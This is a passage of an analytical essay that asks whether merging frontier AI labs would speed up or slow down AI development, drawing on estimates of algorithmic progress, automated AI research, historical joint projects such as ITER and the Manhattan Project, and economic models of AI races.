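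Labs also buy data from outside companies such as Surge AI and Scale AI, which recruit people to write and grade answers. These companies work for several labs, so the labs' purchases probably overlap. Nobody outside the labs can say by how much, since Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what labs spend on data. Some data might remain off limits after a merger, because labs generally promise business customers not to train on their data, and those promises would still apply.

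Some economists expect a shortage of high-quality data to slow AI progress. Other researchers argue that a shortage matters less every year because better algorithms mostly help models learn more from the same data. Recent results suggest that ordinary text is no longer the main constraint. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make that much difference without any improvement in the initial training.

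A project could generate many such tasks itself in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. Medicine, management and laboratory work give slower and less certain feedback, so records of real attempts are more valuable there. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy, and suggest that a lack of data may limit the broad ones more. If so, pooling data would make AI more useful across many jobs but do little to speed up AI research. If the dangerous range begins with AI that can improve AI, pooling data would bring it forward less than pooling chips or methods would.

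### Better algorithms or more compute

The merged project's gain from shared methods also depends on how much progress has come from better methods rather than larger training runs. The contribution of methods is uncertain, but most estimates are large. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed models on a common scale, even if they had not been tested on the same benchmarks. They used it to estimate that the compute needed for a given capability fell roughly sixfold per year, a faster rate than most earlier estimates. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates, from 1.5-fold a year for initial training at small scale, or 2.5-fold at frontier scale, to tenfold for the whole process. The compute needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has fallen by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

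Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year over the long run, and gains in algorithmic efficiency multiply its effect. If efficiency grows threefold a year, algorithms account for about 42% of the combined growth (measured in logarithms, so that the contributions add up). Their share rises to 54% with sixfold gains and 60% with tenfold gains. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further, writing in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. That fits Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

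OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate from 13 models that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Radar Digital gives METR's range as four to ten times and adds that measured capability did not speed up to match. OpenAI may have found better methods that its rivals lack, and a merger would spread them. But the loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, which is a narrow test, and the gain in overall capability could be much smaller.

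Pooled chips would still matter. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding a better algorithm takes experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a model in which spending on compute drives algorithmic progress. In such a model, a lab that stops adding chips soon finds fewer new methods. The merged project's extra compute would help it find more new methods, though with the diminishing returns that λ describes.

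### When AI does the research

Automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of developing their successors, changes how much merging would add, because the chips that run experiments can also run AI researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months.

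The most detailed outside evidence so far is METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, which included interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. Anthropic's own policy sets the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already crossed it, as she writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

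If the speed-up had other causes, different parts of a merger would be valuable. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was catching up on reasoning models, sharing methods would have brought the gain forward. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a lab has good reason to give researchers more compute for experiments when they become more productive. Allowing for that, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but Tadepalli's point concerns all R&D compute.

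Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45. The formula can show how the effect of a merger changes as AI takes over the work. Suppose the number of AI systems doing research grows in proportion to the chips available, and a project obtains either four times the chips or four times the human staff.

| Share of research labour that AI supplies | Speed with four times the chips, same staff | Speed with four times the staff, same chips |
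|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Half | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| All | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The exponents add up to one, so these figures include no parallelization penalty. Adding one with λ = 0.5 would reduce each figure to its square root, so four times the chips would double the speed under full automation. Either way, pooling staff adds about as much speed as pooling chips when people do all the work, and adds none when AI does all of it.

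Before that point, some people might become more valuable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that are all necessary, some of which only humans can do at first. If AI finishes the coding in minutes but a person must still judge which result to trust, the shortage of good judgement limits how fast research can go. A merger that brought together the few people who are best at those remaining tasks could then have a larger effect than their share of the workforce suggests.

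### Does experiment compute limit the feedback?

AI researchers might improve algorithms, which would make the next AI researchers better, and so on. Whether this can continue without many more chips is disputed. Whitfill and Wu set out the disagreement with the fuller research production function:

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

*A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* the compute for experiments, *L* the research labour, and θ a constant. The exponent φ shows how existing progress affects further progress, and a lower φ means that discoveries get harder to find. The function *F* combines compute and labour according to their elasticity of substitution, σ. Researchers can largely make up for a shortage of experiments when σ is above one, but when it is below one they eventually need more chips to keep learning.

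Explosive growth in algorithms with a fixed stock of chips requires φ + λ > 1 if σ is above one. If σ is below one, it requires φ > 1. Progress would then accelerate even with a constant human workforce, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Treating all research compute alike gave 2.58, which makes a software-only explosion look possible. Counting the near-frontier experiments each lab could run gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

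We can't tell from the data which figure is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab always spent a third as much compute on research as on training, but the later estimate for OpenAI is that it spent nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but they warn that if it changed over time, the estimate based on near-frontier experiments could be badly distorted.

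People who expect rapid feedback point to the returns on research effort. The usual measure, *r*, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above one and compute isn't a bottleneck. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but describes the evidence on the compute bottleneck as mixed. A possible objection is that *r* is inflated because methods look better in hindsight, after labs have used them on larger models. Davidson accepts this but expects the correction to be small, since labs probably measure progress every few months, before training compute has grown much.

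Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious about the present. Assuming *r* is 1, they calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the ECI made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, although they think it has been rising. The threshold would fall to about 13% if *r* were 1.2, and to about 8%, below their 9% estimate, if *r* were 1.9.

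METR's investigators saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI has sped up its progress. In an October report, covered in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab said AI had not made a significant difference, even though it wrote most of the lab's production code. The lab's internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab attributed an unusually good model to more compute and organisational investment. In an interview at the end of November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building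 its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed within weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant something broader than a measurable speed-up. Unlike the interview, the October report gave figures, so it is the better evidence, but only for the period it covered.

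People who think compute is the bottleneck have more reason to expect pooled chips to speed up progress. If experiments are the scarce input, a merger immediately provides more of them. Merging would matter less if labour can replace experiments, because a single lab with capable AI researchers could then accelerate by itself. But the extra chips would relieve the bottleneck only if the project kept its models about the same size. If a project with four times the compute also made its training run four times as large, it could run no more near-frontier experiments than one of the original labs, and only a quarter as many as the four labs together.

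Gan models the period when AI is doing much of the work, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. In the scenario Gan adopts, this takes a lab 18 months at full speed. Each lab's progress depends on its own research compute, with an exponent of 0.5. Putting four times the compute into the same equation shortens the period to about 11 months. The period would be about 9 months with an exponent of 1, and about 14 with 0.25. If every lab published its findings immediately, as in Gan's idealised version of open source, all of them would already be working from the same frontier, and a merger would have no unpublished methods to combine.

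## Whether joint projects have been faster or slower than rivals

The estimates of a head start so far assume that a merged project would use its chips, people and methods about as well as separate labs do. Some readers of Forethought's essay on centralising Western AI development doubted this and thought a merger would slow AI down.

One commenter thought an essay on centralising AI development had missed the most important consideration, that centralising would probably "massively slow down" progress. A later commenter credits this view to John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, and agrees, citing bureaucracy. Someone asked whether centralisation had slowed the American nuclear programme. The reply was that almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before the Manhattan Project, so the project started an effort rather than merging existing ones. Fusion, according to the same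 reply, had many projects in the 1960s, and people were learning quickly until the field centralised and progress became very slow.

Xavier_ORourke, commenting on another copy of Forethought's essay, argued that a single project would probably have worse management than the best of several competitors. In this view, a lab's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which research to back, how to fix failing training runs and how teams share what they know, so a badly run organisation could make less progress than a well-run one with a tenth of its budget.

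Some invented numbers show how much that last point could matter. Suppose four labs have equal resources, but differences in management make their speeds vary with a standard deviation of about 30%. The fastest of the four would typically be about 1.3 times as fast as an average one. If methods take 6 to 12 months to reach rivals, four merged labs with average management would start out only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as an average separate lab, or about as fast as the fastest lab would have been alone. If the members could agree on which lab was fastest, they could speed up the merged project by putting that lab's managers in charge.

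Rose Hadshar, who wrote the essay with Davidson, replied that it does list bureaucracy and reduced innovation as things that could slow progress. She tentatively agreed that centralising was more likely to slow AI down, but said she might change her mind if the project had a lot more compute. Davidson conceded that the essay treats bureaucracy only as a threat to America's lead over China, while someone who wants more time for alignment research could welcome it. He does not favour slowing down this way, because it would make the project less competent at everything, including safety.

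### Where a merger loses time

A lab's chief executive can approve a large training run after talking to a few colleagues. A project with several owners may need every owner's consent, so any of them could delay it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) thinks many international organisations are too slow to run a competitive AGI project, and that agreeing on a treaty-based one could take a long time. He prefers one or more companies that investors worldwide can buy into. Slow negotiations would only postpone the gain from pooling, since the labs would keep working in the meantime. But a merger that stopped work for 11 months would cancel the whole head start that five American labs could gain in training compute at recent growth rates.

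Governments would probably classify some of the work. A top-secret clearance can take most of a year for a new American applicant, and foreign nationals, who make up a large part of the labs' research staff, generally can't get one.

Other researchers might leave because they dislike the new management. J. Daniel Kim's *Predictable Exodus* used US census data on high-tech start-ups and found that 33% of the workers who joined a company through an acquisition left within a year, compared with 12% of its ordinary hires. Like those workers, most of the staff in a merger of labs would not have chosen their new employer.

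### The Manhattan Project

The US Army took over work on the atomic bomb in the summer of 1942 and tested one less than three years later, in July 1945. Vannevar Bush, who organised American wartime science, had told President Roosevelt in March 1942 that a weapon might be ready in 1944. The project was up to a year and a half late, and it cost about $2 billion, roughly five times an estimate from the end of 1942. The project was still very fast for a new industry that employed well over 100,000 people.

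The commenter was mostly right that the Manhattan Project started from scratch. Britain already had a bomb programme, though, and sent many of its scientists to America after the two governments agreed to cooperate in 1943. In that respect the project was a merger, but most of its speed came from new money and new factories.

Few people had to approve decisions about the Manhattan Project. As Bostrom notes, only a handful of congressional leaders knew about it, and Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt's death made him president. The project's military head, General Leslie Groves, could order a clearance for Robert Oppenheimer over security officers' objections. Governments sharing an AI project would probably not give one person that much authority.

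Groves also funded plants for three ways of enriching uranium at the same time, and reactors to make plutonium as an alternative. When scientists at Los Alamos concluded in July 1944 that their gun-type design would not work with plutonium, they moved most of their effort to implosion, which a small group had been studying since 1943. A central project can keep a fallback if someone pays for work that may turn out to be unnecessary.

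Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project's early pace. By the end of 1944, American investigators had captured papers showing that Germany was nowhere near building one. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left, but the project did not slow down. An organisation that is already moving fast may not slow down when its rival disappears.

### ITER

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has seven members. The European Union pays almost half the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States share the rest equally. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER*, the first plan was to finish construction in 2016 and start experiments in 2020, for $10 billion.

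Before the ITER project began, France and Japan both wanted to host it, and their 18-month deadlock ended only in 2005. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reports that Japan got the right to name the first director general as consolation, and that the partners then let it name the second too. Osamu Motojima, the second director general, said he could not always appoint the best-qualified people regardless of nationality. The chairman of ITER's council disagreed, saying Motojima had that freedom but did not always resist political pressure. An outside review called the leadership weak and warned that the project "could drift out of control". A 2011 review had already raised many of the same problems.

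Most ITER members contribute parts rather than money. Scientific American's *Nuclear Fusion Project Struggles to Put the Pieces Together*, first published by Nature in 2012, explains how this slowed the project. No single body controlled the budget, so designs went back and forth between ITER's central staff and national agencies, which wanted contracts for their own companies. Europe was responsible for the reactor building, but the central staff could not specify it until the other agencies described the equipment that would go inside. When the technical director, Rem Haange, arrived in 2011, the agencies had not supplied any of that data.

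ITER's members divided the work among themselves and could change the division. Europe was to make seven of the steel vacuum vessel's nine sectors and South Korea two, until an agreement in 2016 moved two of Europe's to South Korea. South Korea finished its four in November 2024. Europe delivered the last of its five in October 2026, 16 years after manufacturing began, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026).

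ITER's latest schedule, given in its *Press Conference Summary* (2024), puts the start of research in 2034, full magnetic energy in 2036 and the first use of deuterium-tritium fuel, which the reactor needs to produce large amounts of power, in 2039. The deuterium-tritium date was 2035 in the previous plan, so it slipped by four years. That plan also scheduled a first plasma for 2025, but only as a brief test of an incomplete machine, so the nine years between that test and the 2034 start overstate the latest delay. In 2012, ITER planned its first power-producing experiments for late 2027 or early 2028, and that date has since slipped by at least 11 years.

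The members' costs have also risen. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in 2014 that the estimated cost of the American share had grown by almost $3 billion since 2006. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the 2024 delay alone would cost another €5 billion. In October 2025, the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution at €25.8 billion, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026). The total is hard to calculate because each member values its own parts in its own currency.

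Joint ownership doesn't explain all of ITER's delays. ITER also blames the pandemic, optimistic planning, faulty components and the difficulty of building a reactor almost ten times as large as any earlier one of its type. France's nuclear regulator briefly stopped assembly in 2022 over radiation shielding, and it might have done the same to a French project. The National Ignition Facility, a laser fusion laboratory that the United States built alone, opened in 2009, more than five years late and at over three times its original budget. In December 2022, about a decade after its target date, it first got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers put in.

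ITER has recently done better without changing its membership. Its council reported in November 2025 that the project was somewhat ahead of schedule and spending less than planned (ITER, 2025). World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that workers had installed six of the nine reactor modules by July 2026, the sixth almost six months early. Management therefore seems to matter as well as structure, although the schedule had recently been made much longer, which made it easier to keep.

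The commenters disagreed about whether centralised funding had stopped people from trying other designs. One replied to the fusion example that today's start-ups depend on better magnets, electronics and manufacturing, and that fusion probably centralised because it was hard. Another answered that supporters of one large tokamak, a doughnut-shaped reactor like ITER, had won most government funding for about half a century, leaving too little for other designs. A third estimated that about half of today's fusion companies use non-tokamak designs from the 1960s, and noted that researchers could have tried ceramic superconductors in tokamaks in the 1990s. Missing technology could explain why nobody has a power plant, and centralised funding could explain why so few people tested the alternatives. But none of the alternatives has produced a commercial power plant either, so it is hard to say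 how much the focus on tokamaks delayed fusion.

### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider also belonged to many states, but it came much closer to its plan. Member states approved it in December 1994 and later set a completion date of 2005 and a budget of 2.6 billion Swiss francs for the machine. A review in 2001 found an overrun of about 480 million francs, or 18%. The collider circulated its first beam in September 2008, but nine days later a faulty connection between magnets caused damage that took more than a year to repair. Physicists began taking data at half the design energy in March 2010 and announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in July 2012.

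CERN had several advantages over ITER. Its member states pay mostly in cash, in proportion to national income, so CERN could choose suppliers and change the design itself. It also had an experienced staff and a 27-kilometre tunnel from its previous collider. The United States and Japan contributed parts, and one American-built magnet assembly failed a pressure test in 2007, but CERN did not depend on such contributions for most of the machine.

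Congress had already cancelled the strongest competitor, the American Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. It would have reached almost three times the energy of CERN's collider. The American project was mainly national, and the joint European one outlasted it, partly because CERN's treaty gives it a steadier budget than Congress gave the American project. CERN still had a reason to hurry, because Fermilab's older Tevatron near Chicago kept searching for the Higgs until 2011.

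CERN also kept some rivalry inside the project. Two large teams, ATLAS and CMS, built different detectors and analysed their data separately, so each could check the other's discoveries. An AI project could also have two teams build separate models, but they would have to divide the chips, while ATLAS and CMS could both use the same collider.

### The human genome, before and after Celera

A serious rival to the Human Genome Project appeared halfway through, so the project's pace can be compared before and after. Coral's *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* recommends the project as a model for AI. The US government launched it in 1990 with a plan to spend $3 billion over 15 years, and Britain's Wellcome Trust became another major funder. Many laboratories shared the work, and by 1998 they had sequenced only a few per cent of the genome.

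In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years for about $300 million. Within days the Wellcome Trust greatly increased its funding for the public Human Genome Project. The public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003, added a rough draft due in 2001, and then moved the draft to the spring of 2000. It also concentrated most of the sequencing in a few large centres. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000. The public project declared the genome finished in April 2003, more than two years ahead of the original plan, at a cost of about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

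Celera clearly changed the public project's deadlines, but it was not the only reason the project sped up. The project had always planned to spend its first years on maps and better methods before sequencing at scale. Both sides also used new automated machines that arrived in 1998 from a sister company of Celera. Celera had help from the public project too, because it combined its own data with the sequences the project published every day.

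Competition to sequence the human genome came with secrecy. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Heidi Williams (2013) compared genes that Celera sequenced first and temporarily restricted by licence with genes that were in the public domain from the start. The restrictions reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by about 20–30%. A merger of AI labs would remove such barriers between its members, as the earlier estimates of shared methods assumed, but it would also remove the kind of competition from Celera that made the public genome project move faster.

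### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to get COVID-19 vaccines by January 2021. It began with about $10 billion and had committed about $18 billion by the end of the year. It backed six separate candidates, two for each of three kinds of technology, instead of merging the vaccine makers. The government paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines worked, and it helped companies overlap stages of testing that normally follow one another.

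American regulators authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. Only about 3 million Americans had received a dose by the end of December, against a target of 20 million. Pfizer had accepted a large advance order but no federal money for development, so Warp Speed deserves less credit for that vaccine than for Moderna's.

Of the other four candidates, Johnson & Johnson's received authorisation in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. AstraZeneca's and Sanofi and GSK's never received it in the United States. If the government had merged all six efforts and chosen one technology, a wrong choice could have delayed vaccination by between two months and a year and a half. Supporting all six meant paying for vaccines the country barely used, but a longer pandemic would have cost much more. Warp Speed did pool some resources, including networks of trial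 sites and a common safety monitoring board, but it kept the companies under separate management.

### Google Brain and DeepMind

In AI itself, the closest case is Google's merger of Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023. Each had been training its own large language models, PaLM at Brain and Gopher and Chinchilla at DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that one team backed by Google's computing power would significantly speed up progress.

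The merger evidently did not halt Google's AI work. The merged lab announced Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, less than eight months after the merger. Google reported that the largest version beat OpenAI's GPT-4, released about nine months earlier, on most of the benchmarks it tested. Gemini 2.5 reached the top of a popular public ranking in March 2025, and Gemini 3 led many benchmarks that November.

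It's much harder to tell whether the merger made that work faster. ChatGPT had alarmed Google's management a few months earlier, so Google would probably have moved people and chips to language models even without the merger. Google doesn't publish the lab's budget, and it had no public schedule to compare with the outcome. The lab's October 2026 progress report doesn't isolate the merger's effect. Google already owned both labs, so it could choose a leader and reassign chips without negotiating. Merging OpenAI with Anthropic would be harder, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a competitor.

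### Studies of company mergers

Economists have many more cases to study in the drug industry. In *How mergers affect innovation* (2019), Justus Haucap, Alexander Rasch and Joel Stiebale compared patents and research spending before and after mergers among drug companies in Europe, using matched companies as a comparison in case the merging firms were already unusual. Patents and research spending both fell substantially at the merged companies. In an article about the research, which covered 65 mergers, Haucap and Stiebale reported that both also fell by more than 20% at competing companies within four years.

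Patricia Danzon, Andrew Epstein and Sean Nicholson (2007) found a milder effect in *Mergers and acquisitions in the pharmaceutical and biotech industries*, which covers 383 companies from 1988 to 2001. Companies in trouble are more likely to merge, so a simple comparison could make mergers look responsible for problems that came before them. After adjusting for how likely each company was to merge, the economists found that research spending at large merged companies grew about as fast as at similar companies that stayed separate.

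Mergers also affect which projects survive. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects and found that development of an acquired drug was about 23% less likely to continue if the buyer already had an overlapping drug. Some of these cuts may have avoided duplicated work, but the pattern was strongest where the buyer faced little competition, which suggests that some buyers were protecting existing products.

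Evidence from the semiconductor industry points in the other direction. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) uses a model of the processor market, based on sales and quality data, to estimate that processors would have improved 4.2% faster if Intel had faced no competition from AMD. Intel would have kept more of the profit and still needed to persuade customers to replace their old computers. This result comes from simulating the market without AMD, not from observing a merger. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) studies Sematech, a research consortium that 14 American chip companies formed with government support in 1987. It estimates that the members together cut their research spending by about $300 million a year, probably because they no longer needed to duplicate one another's work.

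None of these studies measured how soon a company reached a fixed technical goal, the measure that matters for timelines. Drug companies may merge to cut costs or raise prices, while governments might keep a joint AI project's budget intact. If a merger did cut total research effort by 20%, the project would be about 11% slower, under the earlier assumption that progress grows with the square root of effort. A project combining four labs would then move at about 1.1–1.25 times a separate lab's speed at first, instead of 1.2–1.4 times.

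### What the fast projects had in common

| Project | Control of the money | Alternatives kept going | Competition | Result against plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One general | Several routes to a bomb | Feared German programme | Up to a year and a half late |
| ITER | Seven members' agencies | One reactor design | No comparable project for most of its history | At least 11 years late since 2012 |
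| Large Hadron Collider | Mostly CERN | One machine, two detector teams | Tevatron | First beam three years late |
| Human Genome Project | A few public and charitable funders | Several centres, mostly one method | Celera from 1998 | More than two years early |
| Operation Warp Speed | One federal programme | Six vaccines | Between the companies | Vaccines on time, doses late |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Not public | OpenAI and others | No public plan |

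ITER and the Large Hadron Collider are the most useful projects to compare because both are large scientific machines with many member states. CERN, which held most of the money for the collider and could place its own contracts, finished about three years late. ITER, which had to assemble its members' contributions, has slipped by more than a decade. The way members paid can't account for the whole difference, because CERN also had simpler physics to deal with, an existing tunnel and decades of experience.

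Competition has had a less consistent effect on speed. Celera's rivalry sped up the public genome project, but the Manhattan Project kept its pace after the German threat had gone. The quickest projects all had a specific goal that their funders badly wanted by a certain date. The Manhattan Project and Warp Speed also funded alternative methods when they were unsure which would work. The science was fairly settled in both cases. Physicists had understood the basics of fission since 1939, and vaccine researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years. AI developers similarly have a working method for building better models, but they have no comparable method for making very capable models safe.

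Six cases are too few to separate these causes, and people tend to remember the famous ones. Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project gets less attention, although it was a joint AI effort. The trade ministry ran it with the country's large computer companies from 1982 to 1992 and built it around logic programming and specialised machines. General-purpose computers caught up with those machines, which few customers wanted. Joint projects would look worse if the list included more such failures, and competition would look worse if it included failed private labs.

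The legal form of an AI merger could therefore matter more than the number of chips it combines. A company that bought its rivals would control all their money and computers at once, as Google did. A treaty project would have many of ITER's problems if its members lent chips that stayed under national control and expected jobs and contracts in return. It might never use its head start. Unless a ban applied to everyone else, faster companies outside the project would reach the dangerous range first.

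## How ending the race would change the speed a developer chooses

Even a well-run joint project would have to decide how fast to go, and supporters of pooling think this decision matters more than the number of chips. They expect a project without race pressure to use more of its capacity for safety work or serving customers. If they are right, the third step of the objection fails, because the project could reach the dangerous range sooner but would choose not to.

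Statements by the labs' leaders support this. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google's AI lab and xAI agreed within a day. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. A few days earlier, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, reported a similar wish at OpenAI. If the executives mean what they say, they would develop AI more slowly together than they do apart. But these statements commit them to little, and economists' models of the race give a better idea of how large the effect could be.

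### Fewer teams, fewer shortcuts

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the earliest formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, a measure of how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

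Suppose μ and enmity are both 1 and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With *n* teams, each then chooses a safety level of 1/*n*. Merging five teams into two therefore lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 50%. Armstrong and colleagues say the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge. But they also found that adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, the winner is more likely to be a skilled team that didn't need shortcuts.

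When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes 30% of the possible precautions, and one that is 0.6 ahead takes 60%. This is close to Brundage's argument that a very large lead would let a project be careful.

However, the model only describes how many precautions the winner skips, not when it finishes. It also treats a merged team as no more capable than the teams it replaced. We need other models to draw any conclusions about timelines.

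### Dividing the same resources among fewer firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put a larger share of it into speed, so total speed and the risk of doom both rise.

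A toy version with invented rules shows why. Suppose each of *N* equal firms wins with a probability equal to its share of all the spending on speed. A winner that put a fraction *a* of its resources into speed then succeeds safely with probability 1 − *a*. Each firm does best by choosing

*a* = (*N* − 1) / (2*N* − 1)

In the toy model, five firms would each spend 44% of their resources on speed, while two firms would each spend 33%. Merging five firms into two would cut total speed by a quarter, even with the same total number of chips. Spending more on speed raises a firm's chance of winning by lowering its rivals' chances, and one of two equal firms has less to gain this way than one of five. A lone firm would spend nothing on speed, because in this model it loses nothing by waiting.

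Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward. That result holds the number of firms constant, so the industry's total resources grow. A merger leaves the total unchanged and reduces the number of firms, so their finding about a fixed pool of resources applies instead, and it predicts slower development. The result about extra resources therefore doesn't support the objection to pooling, even though a merged project has more resources than any of its members had. It applies when a government gives the labs new money. A national project on the scale of Apollo would both merge the labs and add money, which would have opposite effects on the speed of development.

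This defence of pooling leaves out the larger training runs and shared methods that a merger makes possible. Total speed is calculated by adding up the firms' spending, so a chip counts the same whether it belongs to one of five labs or to a single project. If the gains from merging were large enough, a merged project could spend less on speed and still reach the same capabilities sooner.

In the model, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda's explanation, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, is "Because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources have opposite effects above and below the critical level.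 When there are few firms, more resources can make development both safer and faster, because each firm has enough for both. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A well-funded joint project might reach the dangerous range earlier and still be less likely to cause a catastrophe.

Partial mergers look worse in an earlier model by one of the same economists. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless, perhaps because each has a smaller chance at the prize. Merging five labs into two would therefore increase recklessness, and only merging all of them would remove the danger. The two models differ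 on whether going from five labs to two is an improvement, but going from two to one is an improvement in both.

### What a month of delay is worth

Gan calculates how competition affects the timeline over the period of automated AI research described earlier, which takes 18 months at full speed. Each lab chooses a research share, the fraction of its compute it spends on making models more capable. This share is 50% at full speed. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

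Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and progress grows with the square root of research compute. With these assumptions, the number of months a lab takes at a research share of *x* per cent is

*T* = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/*x*))

A share of 50% gives a period of 18 months. Halving the share to 25% lengthens the period only to 22 months, because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later level.

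Delay helps in the model because safety researchers keep learning. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. But delay also adds risk by keeping dangerous models in use for longer. Gan combines these effects in *V*, the value of a month, which measures how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe over the whole period. A *V* of 1% means a month of delay lowers this sum by 0.01.

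A lab slows down until the next month of delay is no longer worth it. With *N* racing labs, that happens where

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

and under a common rule, which sets the same research share for all labs to maximise their joint payoff, where

*V* = *r*

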